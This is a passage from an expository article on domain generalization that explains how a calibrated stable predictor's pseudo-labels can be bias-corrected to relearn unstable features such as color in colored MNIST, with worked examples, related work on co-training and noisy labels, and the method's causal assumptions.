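# Using unstable features at test time with a stable predictor as the guide

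## What accuracy does a predictor lose by ignoring unstable features?

A predictor is a program that takes a description of a case and outputs a guess about it. A classifier is a predictor that guesses the case's class, such as whether a photograph shows a cow or a camel. Machine learning builds predictors from examples that come with the right answer, called the label. Features are the properties of a case that help with the guess, such as the outline of the animal in the photograph or the color of the ground under it.

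A domain is a setting that supplies data, such as one hospital, one country or one wildlife camera. A predictor usually learns from a few domains and is then used in a new one, the target domain, where no examples have been labeled yet. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) uses cows and camels to show what can go wrong. In the training photographs, cows mostly stand on green pasture and camels mostly stand on sand, so a network can reach a low training error by relying on the landscape. It may then misclassify a cow on a beach.

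A stable feature is a feature X_S for which Pr[Y | X_S], the probability of the label Y given the feature, is the same in every domain. An unstable feature X_U is one for which Pr[Y | X_U] changes between domains. Much of the literature calls unstable features "spurious", but they can be very informative within a single domain. Stability concerns only the link from feature to label, so a stable feature may be common in one domain and rare in another. *GRIT* (2025), a paper on finding unstable features using paired examples, builds this into its definition.

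*A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) describes a model that learned from hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Patients with asthma died less often in those records because the hospital more often sent them straight to intensive care. The model was meant to help decide whom to admit, and it would have rated asthmatics as low risk before they had received any such care. Asthma is an unstable feature here, but it presumably still helps predict the risk of patients who have not yet been treated, with the direction of the effect reversed.

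A stable predictor uses only stable features. Its benchmark is the oracle, the best predictor one could train with true labels from the target domain, which are unavailable in practice. The accuracy a stable predictor loses by ignoring unstable features is the difference between the oracle's accuracy and its own.

### Colored MNIST and three ways to treat color

The standard test case is a small dataset that Arjovsky and colleagues built from MNIST, a collection of grayscale images of handwritten digits, setting every relevant quantity themselves. They give digits 0 to 4 the preliminary label 0 and digits 5 to 9 the label 1, then flip the label at random in a quarter of the images. The shape of the digit therefore agrees with the final label 75% of the time, and no predictor that uses shape alone can do better. They then color each image red or green to match the final label, except in 20%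 of images in the first training domain, 10% in the second and 90% in the test domain.

Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both training and test, so it is stable. Color agrees 80% or 90% of the time in training but 10% at test, so it is unstable. Because the coloring step depends only on the final label, shape and color are independent within each class. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood, Singh et al., 2023) calls a stable and an unstable feature complementary when they have this property.

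Suppose someone has labeled images from the two training domains and must classify unlabeled images from the third. One option is to keep using color as it was used in training. Ordinary training does this, and a network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained that way had 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% at test. A second option is to drop color and rely on shape, which gives 75% accuracy in any domain if all goes well. The third is to relearn how color relates to the label in the target domain, using the stable predictor's predictions there in place of the missing labels and correcting for their error rate. Eastwood, Singh and colleagues proposed a method of this sort, Stable Feature Boosting (SFB).

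### How much color can add to shape

Whether relearning is worthwhile depends on how much more accurate the oracle is than the stable predictor, which can be calculated for colored MNIST. In the training domain where color agrees with the label 90% of the time, assuming the two classes are equally common, both features are right in 0.75 × 0.9 = 67.5% of images, only color is right in 22.5%, only shape in 7.5%, and neither in 2.5%.

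A predictor can tell only whether shape and color point to the same label, not which kind of image it has. They agree in 70% of images, and their shared answer is then right about 96% of the time (67.5 out of 70). In the other 30% they conflict, and color is right 75% of the time (22.5 out of 30). The best rule is therefore to answer with color every time, which scores 90%. Taking shape into account changes none of these answers, but it separates the nearly certain ones from those that are 75% certain.

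The general rule follows from odds. When features are independent within each class and the classes are balanced, the odds that each feature gives multiply. A feature that agrees 75% of the time gives odds of 3 to 1, one that agrees 90% of the time gives 9 to 1, and in a conflict the larger number settles the answer. A feature that agrees only 10% of the time is just as useful as one that agrees 90% of the time, provided the predictor reads it in reverse. Write a_S for the share of cases in which the stable feature agrees with the label (at least one half) and a_U for the share in which the unstable feature does. Then

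best joint accuracy = max(a_S, a_U, 1 − a_U).

When shape is 75% accurate, color raises accuracy only in domains where it agrees with the label more than 75% or less than 25% of the time. The table applies the formula across domains. "Color as in training" means always answering with color, the rule a model would ideally learn from ordinary training on the two training domains.

| Color agrees with label | Color as in training | Shape only (stable) | Oracle | Lost by ignoring color |
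|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% | 25 points |
| 90% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 15 points |
| 80% | 80% | 75% | 80% | 5 points |
| 60% | 60% | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 20% | 20% | 75% | 80% | 5 points |
| 10% | 10% | 75% | 90% | 15 points |
| 0% | 0% | 75% | 100% | 25 points |

At the test domain's 10%, then, a stable predictor gives up 15 points, and someone who trusts color as before gives up 80.

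In the middle band, color changes no answers but still affects confidence. If color agrees with the label 70% of the time, the oracle is right in 87.5% of the cases where shape and color point to the same label and in about 56% of those where they conflict, which helps when doubtful cases can be passed to a human. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of the danger in using color this way, with colored MNIST reduced to these two binary features. Shape agrees with the label 90% of the time, and color agrees 80% and 75% of the time in two training domains. A predictor fitted to both features gives the same answers as shape alone in every domain. Its squared loss, which penalizes misplaced confidence, is a little lower in training (0.15 against 0.18 in the first domain). When color reverses and agrees only 10% of the time,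 that misplaced confidence raises its loss to 0.28, while the stable predictor's loss stays at 0.18.

In colored MNIST, the best predictor under the formula follows a single feature, because there is only one binary feature of each kind. The result changes if there is a second unstable feature, and shape and the two unstable features each agree with the label 75% of the time, independently within each class. Two features that agree then outweigh the third, because their joint odds are 9 to 1 and its odds are 3 to 1, so the best rule is to follow the majority. All three are right in 42.2% of cases and exactly two are right in another 42.2%, so the majority is right 84.4% of the time, although neither unstable feature would improve on shape's accuracy by itself. If shape stays at 75%, two unstable features begin to help once each agrees with the label more than about 63% of the time. At 70%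 each, they raise accuracy from 75% to 80.5%.

If features can take more than two values, one stable and one unstable feature can be more accurate together than either is alone. Suppose shape predicts the label 75% of the time, half of the images are gray, and color agrees with the label 95% of the time in the other half. Using color alone and guessing on the gray images gives 72.5% accuracy, which is worse than shape. Using color where there is any and shape for the gray images gives 85%. Real features are mostly graded like this, so the binary formula probably understates what a moderately informative unstable feature can add. The formula also assumes that the features are independent within each class. If the label is 1 exactly when two coin flips differ, for example, neither flip alone predicts the label better than chance, but the two together determine it.

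### Winning on average and losing in the worst case

Fixed use of color can end at 10% accuracy, but whether it is worth the risk depends on what one wants to minimize. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) describes the two usual goals. If R^e(f) is the expected loss of predictor f in domain e, one goal is to minimize the average of R^e(f) over the domains that may come up, and the other is to minimize the largest R^e(f) among them.

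In colored MNIST, maximizing average accuracy can conflict with maximizing worst-case accuracy. Suppose color agrees with the label 90% of the time in most domains and 10% of the time in the rest. Shape alone has 75% average and worst-case accuracy. Color alone has higher average accuracy if more than about 81% of domains are the 90% kind, but its worst-case accuracy is 10%.

With graded features, both the gain from using an unstable feature and the harm it can do may be far larger. In a regression example from Arjovsky and colleagues, the number to predict, Y, equals a feature X_1 plus random noise, and a second feature X_2 equals Y plus noise of variance 1. If the noise in Y has variance 10, a predictor that uses only X_1 has a mean squared error of 10, while the best predictor that uses both features has an error of 10/11, about 0.9. But the second predictor puts a weight of 10/11 on X_2,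 so in a domain where something sets X_2 to a million, its prediction is off by about nine hundred thousand. In this example, a linear rule must ignore X_2 for its error to stay bounded however X_2 shifts.

Subbaswamy and colleagues proved this pattern for linear models with Gaussian noise. In these models, a stable predictor has the same mean squared error in every domain. The oracle does no better than the best stable predictor where the unstable link has strength zero, and with a single unstable link its error falls toward zero as the link grows stronger in either direction. Ignoring an unstable feature therefore loses the most accuracy where the feature is most informative, as at the two ends of the table above. In their worked example, a predictor fitted to all features in one domain has lower error than the stable predictor in an interval of domains around that one, but its error rises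 steeply outside the interval.

They also simulated how far one can trust such a predictor. They drew the strength of the unstable link from a normal distribution centered on its training value, and widened the distribution step by step. For about two thirds of the widths, the predictor with all features was closer to the oracle on average than the stable one, but its worst error was larger at every width.

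A test on real data came out the same way. It used 17,379 hourly records of weather and bicycle rentals, with the four seasons as domains. The predictors were trained on one season and tested on the other three, and this was repeated with each season as the training domain. The stable predictor used humidity and wind speed, while the other also used temperature and felt temperature. In the new seasons, the predictor with all features had a lower average error, 51 against 58, but its errors had a wider range, 105 against 35. The stable predictor had the higher average error even though the search for stable features used held-out data from all four seasons, which would not be available for a truly unseen season.

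*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) provides larger-scale evidence from 16 tasks with tabular data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, Nastl and Hardt selected the features that causally influence the label, since theory often expects causes to be stable. Predictors that used all features were more accurate than those that used only causal features on every task, in both the training domains and new ones. This strongly supports using all features in a fixed predictor by default, but it is weaker evidence about stable features. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) objects that several of the causal features changed their relation to the label between domains, while some of the non-causal ones did not. The study had not first checked whether the causal features were stable.

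Some methods fix a compromise between stability and accuracy instead of using an unstable feature in full or dropping it. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) uses one parameter to move between ordinary least squares and a solution that guards against much stronger shifts. Quantile risk minimization, from Eastwood and colleagues, uses a different parameter to move between optimizing for the typical domain and for the worst one.

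A compromise of this kind can be sensible, but it still applies one rule to all domains, which limits its accuracy in colored MNIST. The accuracy of any fixed rule is linear in a_U, because the share of each of the four kinds of image is linear in a_U. A fixed rule's average accuracy over several domains is therefore its accuracy in a single domain with the average value of a_U. If color agrees with the label 90% of the time in one domain and 10% in another, the average is 50%. At that level color is unrelated to the label, so no fixed rule can average more than 75% over the two domains. The oracle scores 90% in both because it reverses how it uses color in the second domain.

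## How can a model relearn an unstable feature without labels?

The oracle learns from the target domain's labels, so it can reverse its use of color where color's relationship to the label reverses. With only unlabeled images from that domain, we still know Pr[Y | X_S] from the training domains, because X_S is stable. We can also count how often each value of X_S occurs with each value of X_U. Relearning is possible if these together determine Pr[Y | X_S, X_U], the probability of the label given both features.

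A stable predictor and unlabeled data do not, in general, determine how an unstable feature relates to the label. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* gives a counterexample. Let X_S and X_U be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1. In one world, the label is 1 when both flips are 1, and 0 otherwise. In another, it is 1 when X_S is 1 and X_U is 0, and 0 otherwise. The unlabeled data are the same in both worlds. The stable predictor is also the same, because in each world the label is 1 in half of the cases with X_S = 1 and in no others. But X_U = 1 makes a label of 1 more likely in the first world and impossible in the second.

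Theorem 4.4 of the same paper shows that two conditions remove this ambiguity when the label has two values. X_S and X_U must be complementary, meaning independent within each class of the target domain, and X_S must be informative, meaning it helps predict the label there, even slightly. The coin flips break the first condition because, among cases with label 0 in the first world, the two flips are never both 1. When both conditions hold, the stable predictor and the unlabeled data determine Pr[Y | X_S, X_U] exactly, and the proof shows how to compute it.

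For example, suppose the two classes are equally common in the colored MNIST target domain. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and color only 10%. If red is the color that mostly went with label 1 in training, then only 10% of red images in the target domain have label 1.

### Why training the joint predictor gains nothing

An obvious plan is to use the stable predictor to predict labels for the target images, then train on these pseudo-labels as if they were true. The joint predictor would add a fixed shape term to a color term that is adjusted during training. Both terms are log-odds, defined for a probability p as log(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is one half, positive above that and negative below it.

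This plan fails because the pseudo-labels came from the shape term. Suppose each pseudo-label is the stable predictor's most likely class. With a color term of zero, the joint predictor then reproduces every pseudo-label, so no other color term can fit them more accurately.

The same happens with cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor assigned to the label. Suppose each pseudo-label is drawn at random, equal to 1 with the probability the stable predictor assigns to 1. Given the shape, color then carries no further information about the pseudo-label. The best possible forecast is the stable predictor's own probability, so zero is again an optimal color term.

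When the pseudo-labels are the stable predictor's most likely classes and the loss is cross-entropy, color can lower the loss by making the forecasts more confident. This is because the stable predictor always matches these labels but gives them only 75% probability. In the example, the best color term has log-odds of 0.57 and points in the correct, reversed direction. The shape term has log-odds of 1.10, so shape still determines every prediction and accuracy stays at 75%.

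The solution is to train a separate predictor to predict the pseudo-labels from color alone, and combine it with the shape predictor afterward. However, many of the pseudo-labels are wrong, and it is not obvious how much weight color should get.

### Correcting for wrong pseudo-labels

Let Ŷ be the pseudo-label, a random draw that equals 1 with probability Pr[Y = 1 | X_S]. In the example, the stable predictor assigns a probability of 0.75 to the class that the shape suggests. The draw picks that class 75% of the time, and that class is the true label 75% of the time, so the pseudo-label is correct in 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of cases. Let e1 and e0 be its accuracy among cases whose true label is 1 and 0, respectively. Here both are 0.625.

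Suppose 80 of 800 red images from the target domain have label 1, and 50 of those 80 get pseudo-label 1. The other 720 have label 0, but 270 of them also get pseudo-label 1. In total, 320 of the 800 images have pseudo-label 1, so a predictor that uses only color learns that a red image has label 1 with probability 0.40. The true probability is 0.10, so the estimate is on the correct side of one half but far too close to it.

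The general formula comes from the same count. Let p be Pr[Y = 1 | X_U] for some value of X_U, and let q be Pr[Ŷ = 1 | X_U]. Pseudo-label 1 arises either from a case of class 1 with a correct pseudo-label or from a case of class 0 with a wrong one:

q = e1 × p + (1 − e0) × (1 − p).

This step relies on complementarity. The pseudo-label depends only on shape, and within each class shape is independent of color, so the pseudo-labels are equally accurate for red and green images of the same class. Without that, e0 and e1 would differ from color to color. Solving for p gives the bias correction:

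Pr[Y = 1 | X_U] = (Pr[Ŷ = 1 | X_U] + e0 − 1) / (e0 + e1 − 1).

For red images this is (0.40 + 0.625 − 1) / 0.25 = 0.10, which is the true figure.

A rearranged version shows what the correction does. Let π be the share of cases with label 1, which is also the average pseudo-label. Then

p − π = (q − π) / (e0 + e1 − 1).

Errors in the pseudo-labels shrink every color's distance from the base rate π by the same factor, and the correction reverses this. In the example, the distance shrinks to a quarter of its true size. Red images are actually 0.40 below the base rate, but the pseudo-labels put them only 0.10 below it.

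When the classes are balanced, the shrinking never moves an estimate across one half, so color alone gives the right answers even without the correction. When one class is rarer, the shrinking can change the answer. Suppose 20% of cases have label 1, the factor is again a quarter, and 60% of the cases with some value of X_U have label 1. The pseudo-labels give an estimate of only 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.30 for those cases, so an uncorrected predictor would answer 0 when the better answer is 1.

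### Finding e0 and e1 without labels

The correction needs the accuracy of the pseudo-labels, which seems to require the true labels. It does not, provided the stable predictor is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Write f for the probability of label 1 that it states for a case. The true label and the pseudo-label are then like two separate draws from the same weighted coin, so both equal 1 with probability f². Averaging over the unlabeled target data and dividing by the share of cases with label 1, which is the average of f, gives

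e1 = average of f² / average of f,

e0 = average of (1 − f)² / average of (1 − f).

In the example, f is 0.75 for half of the images and 0.25 for the other half. The average of f² is 0.3125 and the average of f is 0.5, so e1 is 0.625, as before.

A little algebra turns the denominator of the correction into something familiar:

e0 + e1 − 1 = variance of f / (π × (1 − π)).

This is the share of the label's variance that the stable feature accounts for. It is zero only when f is the same for every case, meaning the stable feature gives no information about the label in the target domain. The correction divides by this share, so *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* proves as a lemma that it is positive if and only if X_S and Y are dependent.

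### Adding the two predictions together

The last step is to combine the corrected color prediction with the shape prediction. By Bayes' rule, the odds of label 1 are the prior odds times the ratio of the observed features' probability in class 1 to their probability in class 0. For complementary features, this ratio is the product of one ratio for X_S and one for X_U.

The stable prediction already contains the prior odds times the first factor, and the color prediction contains the prior odds times the second. Multiplying their odds would therefore count the prior twice, and the combination has to divide by it once. In log-odds, this gives

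log-odds(Y = 1 | X_S, X_U) = log-odds(Y = 1 | X_S) + log-odds(Y = 1 | X_U) − log-odds(Y = 1).

The last term is zero when the classes are balanced but can matter a lot otherwise. Suppose 10% of cases have label 1 and each of two features alone raises that probability to 50%. Each feature then multiplies the odds by 9, from 1 to 9 up to 1 to 1, so both together raise them to 9 to 1, or 90%. Adding the two log-odds without subtracting the prior log-odds would give 50%, the same as with one feature alone.

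In the running example, the shape term multiplies the odds by 3 or by 1/3. Before correction, a red image has color odds of 2 to 3, which is too weak to outweigh shape. After correction, the odds are 1 to 9, and color decides every answer. The table lists the four kinds of target image. "Shape 1" means that the shape suggests label 1, and the last two columns give the probability of label 1 from each combination.

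| Image | Share of target images | Shape alone | With uncorrected color | With corrected color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape 1, red | 15% | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Shape 1, green | 35% | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Shape 0, red | 35% | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Shape 0, green | 15% | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.75 |

The first two prediction columns are always on the same side of one half, so the uncorrected combination gives the same answers as shape alone and scores 75%. The corrected probabilities match the true ones. They change the answers in the first and last rows, which make up 30% of the images, and raise accuracy there from 25% to 75%. Overall accuracy rises to 90%, the same as the oracle's.

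### Drawn, soft and hard pseudo-labels

The theorem uses pseudo-labels drawn as 0 or 1, but the predicted probability itself, 0.75 or 0.25 in the example, can serve as a soft pseudo-label. Soft pseudo-labels have the same average among red images as drawn ones, 0.40, so the correction and the formulas for e0 and e1 carry over unchanged. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* used drawn labels in its submitted version and switched to probabilities in its final version. The change presumably helps because it removes the randomness of the draw, which cuts the variance of a single pseudo-label among red images in the example from 0.24 to about 0.05.

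A hard pseudo-label is the most likely class. Hard labels are common in practice and more accurate than labels drawn from the predicted probabilities, 75% against 62.5%. They can work here too if the correction uses their own accuracy. Among red images, 30% get the hard label 1, and (0.30 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.50 is again 0.10. Using the drawn labels' accuracy of 0.625 instead gives −0.30, which cannot be a probability.

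Soft and hard pseudo-labels are easy to confuse because papers use the terms differently. *Unifying Invariant and Variant Features for Graph Out-of-Distribution via Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency* (2024) applies the same method to neural networks that classify graphs, and it describes its pseudo-labels as "soft" even though each is the most likely class.

Hard labels can also lose information that matching rates cannot recover. Suppose a disease is rare and the stable predictor's probabilities run from 1% to 30%. Every hard label is then "healthy", and the denominator e0 + e1 − 1 is zero, although the stable predictor is informative. Soft labels keep the difference between a patient at 1% and one at 30%, so the correction can use it.

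### Algorithm 1, line by line

Algorithm 1 in the paper applies these formulas to a finite sample. It takes a calibrated stable predictor f_S and n unlabeled cases from the target domain, each with its stable feature X_S and unstable feature X_U.

1. For each case, compute the soft pseudo-label f_S(X_S).
2. Add up the pseudo-labels. The total n1 is the expected number of cases with label 1.
3. Estimate the pseudo-labels' accuracies, with e1 as the sum of the squared pseudo-labels divided by n1, and e0 as the sum of (1 − pseudo-label)² divided by n − n1.
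4. Fit a classifier that predicts the pseudo-label from X_U alone. With two colors, this amounts to averaging the pseudo-labels of the red images and those of the green ones.
5. Apply the bias correction to the classifier's output, and replace any result below 0 by 0 and any result above 1 by 1.
6. Return a predictor that adds the log-odds of f_S and of the corrected color prediction and subtracts the log-odds of n1/n.

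Only line 4 involves training. The rest is arithmetic on the outputs of the stable predictor f_S, which never changes. Line 6 uses the target domain's class prior, so class frequencies may differ from those in training, as long as Pr[Y | X_S] is the same.

The procedure relearns the relation between color and label from scratch, without using the relation in the training domains, so it makes no difference whether color agreed with the label 90% of the time in training or never appeared. Eastwood, Singh and colleagues point out that the procedure could therefore use a feature that was missing from the training data. Their example is a diabetes predictor that uses age and genetics and later gets unlabeled records that include glucose levels.

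Line 5 limits the corrected value to between 0 and 1 because a finite sample can push it outside that range. If 35% of red images in a small sample had pseudo-label 1 instead of 40%, the corrected value would be −0.10, and line 5 would set it to 0. The log-odds of 0 are minus infinity, so the joint predictor would then assign label 0 to every red image with complete certainty, whatever its shape. This doesn't reduce accuracy in the example, because 0 is the better answer for red images anyway, but the stated confidence is wrong. Keeping the corrected value slightly away from 0 and 1 would give more usable probabilities.

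### More than two classes

With K classes, two error rates no longer describe the pseudo-labels. Their place is taken by a confusion matrix M with K rows and K columns. The entry M[y, y′] is the probability that a case of class y′ gets pseudo-label y. If p is now the list of true class probabilities for some value of X_U, and q the list of pseudo-label probabilities, the earlier counting argument becomes

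q = M p.

Algorithm 2 estimates M without labels by the same reasoning as before. With f_y for the stable predictor's probability of class y,

M[y, y′] = sum of f_y × f_y′ / sum of f_y′,

where both sums run over the target cases. Suppose there are three equally common classes and the stable predictor always gives 70% to one class and 15% to each of the others. M then has 0.535 on the diagonal and 0.2325 everywhere else. If only class A occurs with a certain background, so that p is (1, 0, 0), the pseudo-labels show (0.535, 0.2325, 0.2325), and undoing M restores the certainty.

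The submitted version of *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* applies the inverse of M to q and limits each result to the range from 0 to 1. The final version finds the valid list of probabilities p for which M p is closest to q, which is numerically more stable. To combine the two predictions, the algorithm multiplies them class by class, divides each product by that class's frequency in the target domain and rescales the results to sum to 1. With two classes, this is the same as the log-odds rule.

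This determines p only if M is invertible, and a stable feature can be informative without making M invertible. Suppose the stable feature separates class A perfectly from B and C but does not distinguish B from C. The columns of M for B and C are then identical. A background that occurs only with B and one that occurs only with C produce the same pseudo-labels, so no correction can distinguish them. The stable predictor must have some information about every distinction that the unstable feature is supposed to sharpen.

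### What the consistency theorem promises

Theorem 4.6 in the paper concerns Algorithm 1 as the unlabeled sample grows. It assumes that X_S is stable, that X_S and X_U are complementary, and that X_S is informative in the target domain. If the classifier in line 4 converges to Pr[Ŷ = 1 | X_U] as n goes to infinity, then the output of the algorithm converges to Pr[Y = 1 | X_S, X_U], and its error rate converges to the lowest possible one. (The formal statement in the appendix has the true label Y in the condition on line 4, but the proof uses the pseudo-label.)

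The theorem also assumes that f_S is exactly Pr[Y = 1 | X_S], but any real stable predictor is estimated from training data, and more unlabeled images from the target domain don't reduce its estimation error. The condition on line 4 could also fail, for instance if the classifier there is linear and the real relation is not.

The theorem also doesn't give a rate. Eastwood, Singh and colleagues put the method's statistical efficiency, relative to training on true labels, at e0 + e1 − 1. A simple calculation for the case where color is uninformative gives the same result. For an equally precise estimate, soft pseudo-labels need 1 / (e0 + e1 − 1) times as many images as true labels. When shape is 75% accurate, that is 4 times as many, and drawn pseudo-labels need 16 times as many. If shape were only 55% accurate, e0 + e1 − 1 would be 0.01 and soft pseudo-labels would need 100 times as many.

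With few images, the adapted predictor can be worse than the stable one. Suppose color is unrelated to the label in the target domain, so the best possible accuracy is the 75% that shape gives. In a sample of 25 red and 25 green images, the shapes of the two groups will differ somewhat by chance, and the correction multiplies that difference by four. By a normal approximation, color then has about a 1 in 13 chance of outweighing shape, in which case the adapted predictor would follow color and score 50%. With 100 images of each color, the chance is well below 1 in 1,000.

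Repeating the procedure with the joint predictor's more accurate outputs as new pseudo-labels can get more out of a limited sample. Eastwood, Singh and colleagues do this in some experiments and note that the guarantee no longer applies. The new pseudo-labels depend on color as well as shape, so they are not independent of color within each class, as the derivation of the correction requires.

In the running example, after a perfect first round, the average of the new pseudo-labels among red images is already 0.10, the true value. Applying the correction again, with e0 and e1 computed from the joint predictor, changes this average to −0.09, which line 5 sets to 0. The predicted labels stay the same, but the joint predictor is now 100% confident in predictions that are right 90% of the time.

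### How a student can beat its teacher

In the example, a predictor that sees only color (the student) reaches 90% accuracy after learning only from a predictor that is 75% accurate (the teacher). The student cannot copy the teacher's mistakes because, within each class, color is unrelated to shape and so gives no clue about which images the teacher got wrong. The student can do no better than learn the average pseudo-label for each color, and the mistakes shrink those averages uniformly toward the base rate.

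The teacher therefore only needs to be more accurate than chance, given enough unlabeled data and exact calibration, as long as its mistakes are unrelated to the student's feature. The usual pseudo-label methods for adapting a model at test time instead take labels from the predictions of the model they are adapting. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) covers many of these methods and several ways to clean up their noisy labels, such as comparing neighboring cases.

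Using one feature to label training data for a classifier that uses another goes back at least to *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998), which classifies web pages with few labeled examples. Each page has two descriptions, the words on the page and the words in the links that point to it. In co-training, a classifier for each description labels the unlabeled pages it is most confident about, and both classifiers then learn from the enlarged set.

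They tested this on 1,051 pages from four computer science departments, with the task of recognizing course home pages. Ordinary training on 12 labeled pages gave a combined classifier with an error rate of 11.1%. Co-training on the unlabeled pages as well reduced the error rate to 5.0%. Always answering "not a course page" had an error rate of 22%. But the classifier that used only link text barely improved, from 12.4% to 11.6%. The test also used only one dataset, with five random splits.

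Their theorem is closer to the method here than their experiment is. It assumes that the two descriptions are independent within each class, and that classifiers for the second description can be learned even when some labels are randomly flipped. Given a predictor from the first description that is slightly better than chance, unlabeled data alone are then enough to learn an accurate classifier. The proof treats the weak predictor's guesses as noisy labels for the second description and shows that their error rates on the two classes add up to less than 1, which is equivalent to e0 + e1 > 1 in the notation used here.

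Blum and Mitchell also explain in a footnote that, under their assumptions, unlabeled data narrow the possible answers to the correct pair of classifiers, the same pair with the labels swapped, and two trivial pairs that give every page the same label. The weak predictor needs only a slight bias toward the correct pair to identify it. In colored MNIST, the stable predictor fills this role by showing which color goes with which label.

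Co-training assumes more, however. Each description must be enough to classify every page correctly, whereas neither shape nor color is enough in colored MNIST. The labeled pages it starts with must also come from the same distribution as the unlabeled ones. To combine their two classifiers, Blum and Mitchell multiply the probabilities without dividing by the prior. If 22% of pages are course pages, two classifiers that have learned nothing about a page would each give it a probability of 22%, but this rule would combine them into about 7%.

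A similar correction appears in work on learning from mislabeled data. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) studies binary labels that flip at random at a rate that depends on the true class. It corrects the training loss instead of the finished predictor. If the flip rate is 0.375 for both classes, as for the drawn pseudo-labels in the example, the corrected loss is 2.5 times the loss on the observed label minus 1.5 times the loss on the opposite label. Averaged over the random flips, this equals the loss on the true label. The weights are 0.625 and 0.375, each divided by 0.25, which is the same e0 + e1 − 1 as before.

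They also show that the best classifiers for noisy and clean labels differ only in their thresholds, which matches what happened above when one class was rare. Unlike Theorem 4.6, their analysis includes a finite-sample bound, in which the penalty for a flexible family of predictors can grow in proportion to 1 / (e0 + e1 − 1). The bound covers the predictor that learns from noisy labels, here the color predictor, but not its combination with shape.

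Natarajan and colleagues assume in their theory that the flip rates are known, and in their experiments they choose them by cross-validation, which isn't possible without labels from the target domain. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* mainly adds that pseudo-labels from a calibrated stable predictor are a special kind of noisy label, because their error rates can be calculated from the predictor's own probabilities. The stable predictor is trained on other domains, where labels exist, and it transfers to the target domain because it is stable. The paper's rule for combining the stable and unstable predictors has no counterpart in the work on noisy labels, which is about learning a single predictor.

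## Which conditions does relearning need, and what does each violation cost?

The consistency theorem requires X_S to be stable, informative in the target domain and complementary to X_U. Unlabeled target data cannot confirm all three conditions, so users of the method have to justify them from knowledge of how the data arise.

### Causal graphs that satisfy the conditions

Proposition D.2 in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* describes which causal graphs (diagrams with arrows from causes to effects) are compatible with all three conditions. The graphs include the domain as a variable, with arrows to whatever it alters. The proposition assumes that there are no hidden common causes, and that X_U is unstable and has information about the label that X_S lacks, since otherwise there would be nothing to relearn. Under these assumptions, X_U must be an effect of the label, and the domain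 can influence the label only through X_S.

X_U cannot be a second cause of the label, because two causes of the same label usually become dependent once we know the label. The coin flips in the earlier counterexample both cause the label, so they fail complementarity.

X_S can be a cause of the label. Suppose the label is whether a party guest gets food poisoning. Eating the undercooked chicken is a cause, and staying home from work the next day is an effect. The chicken presumably makes people ill at the same rate everywhere, but how many of them stay home depends on local sick-leave rules. Among guests who are ill, those who ate the chicken are no more likely to stay home than the others, so the two features are complementary. Colored MNIST has the same causal structure, since the shape of the digit determines the label, apart from random flips, and the label determines the color.

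The domain can make X_U unstable without acting on it directly. If more guests eat the chicken in one city than in another, a larger share of the people who stay home in that city are ill, so Pr[Y | X_U] differs between the cities even if their sick-leave rules are the same.

X_S can also be an effect of the label, as long as the domain does not change how the label produces it. For example, an animal's species influences both its outline and the ground it usually stands on, but for a given species only the ground varies from country to country. In this graph, each species must also make up the same share of the animals in every domain.

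An effect of the label may be a stable predictor only when combined with another feature. Suppose the label is whether a car's tank is empty, and the car does not start. Dead batteries are more common in cold regions, so a car that does not start is weaker evidence of an empty tank there. Whether the car starts is therefore an unstable predictor by itself, but it is stable when combined with the state of the battery. The unstable feature to relearn might be whether the driver is walking along the road with a fuel can, which is a more common response to an empty tank in some regions than in others.

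X_S can also be a feature that shares a hidden common cause with the label. For example, a brother's nearsightedness helps predict a child's because they have the same parents. The relationship is stable if the hidden cause does not depend on the domain.

### When complementarity fails without doing harm

If X_S and X_U are not complementary, the method may gain nothing over the stable predictor. In the coin-flip counterexample, unlabeled data cannot distinguish the label Y1 = X_S·X_U from Y2 = X_S·(1 − X_U). The stable predictor is 75% accurate for both. The pseudo-labels average 0.25, the base rate, for both values of X_U, so the correction treats X_U as uninformative and the joint predictor is the same as the stable one. Its accuracy stays at 75%, while the oracle would reach 100%.

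Eastwood, Singh and colleagues describe this as a case of the marginal problem in probability theory, which is to reconstruct a joint distribution from the distributions of its parts. In general, the parts only put bounds on the joint distribution. In the colored MNIST target domain, for example, the share of label 1 among red images could be anywhere from 5% to 55%, given the shape predictor and the unlabeled images. It is 5% if as many label-1 images as possible are green, and 55% if as many as possible are red. Complementarity narrows this range to a single value, 10%.

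### When the unstable feature copies a stable cue

The method can also do harm. Suppose the classes are balanced and there are two stable cues, independent within each class, that agree with the label 80% and 70% of the time. The stable predictor uses both. It is about 90% confident when they point to the same label and follows the stronger one with 63% confidence when they conflict, so its accuracy is 80%. Now suppose the "unstable" feature X_U is a copy of the weaker cue. In a hospital, for example, the weaker cue might be a patient's temperature and X_U a note in the file that says "feverish".

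The copy adds no information, so the best joint predictor is the stable one. Among cases with X_U = 1, the pseudo-labels average 0.70, which is exactly the true share of label 1. The correction, however, assumes that errors in the pseudo-labels have pulled this average toward the base rate. Here e0 and e1 are both about 0.715, so the corrected estimate is

(0.70 + 0.715 − 1) / 0.430 = 0.966.

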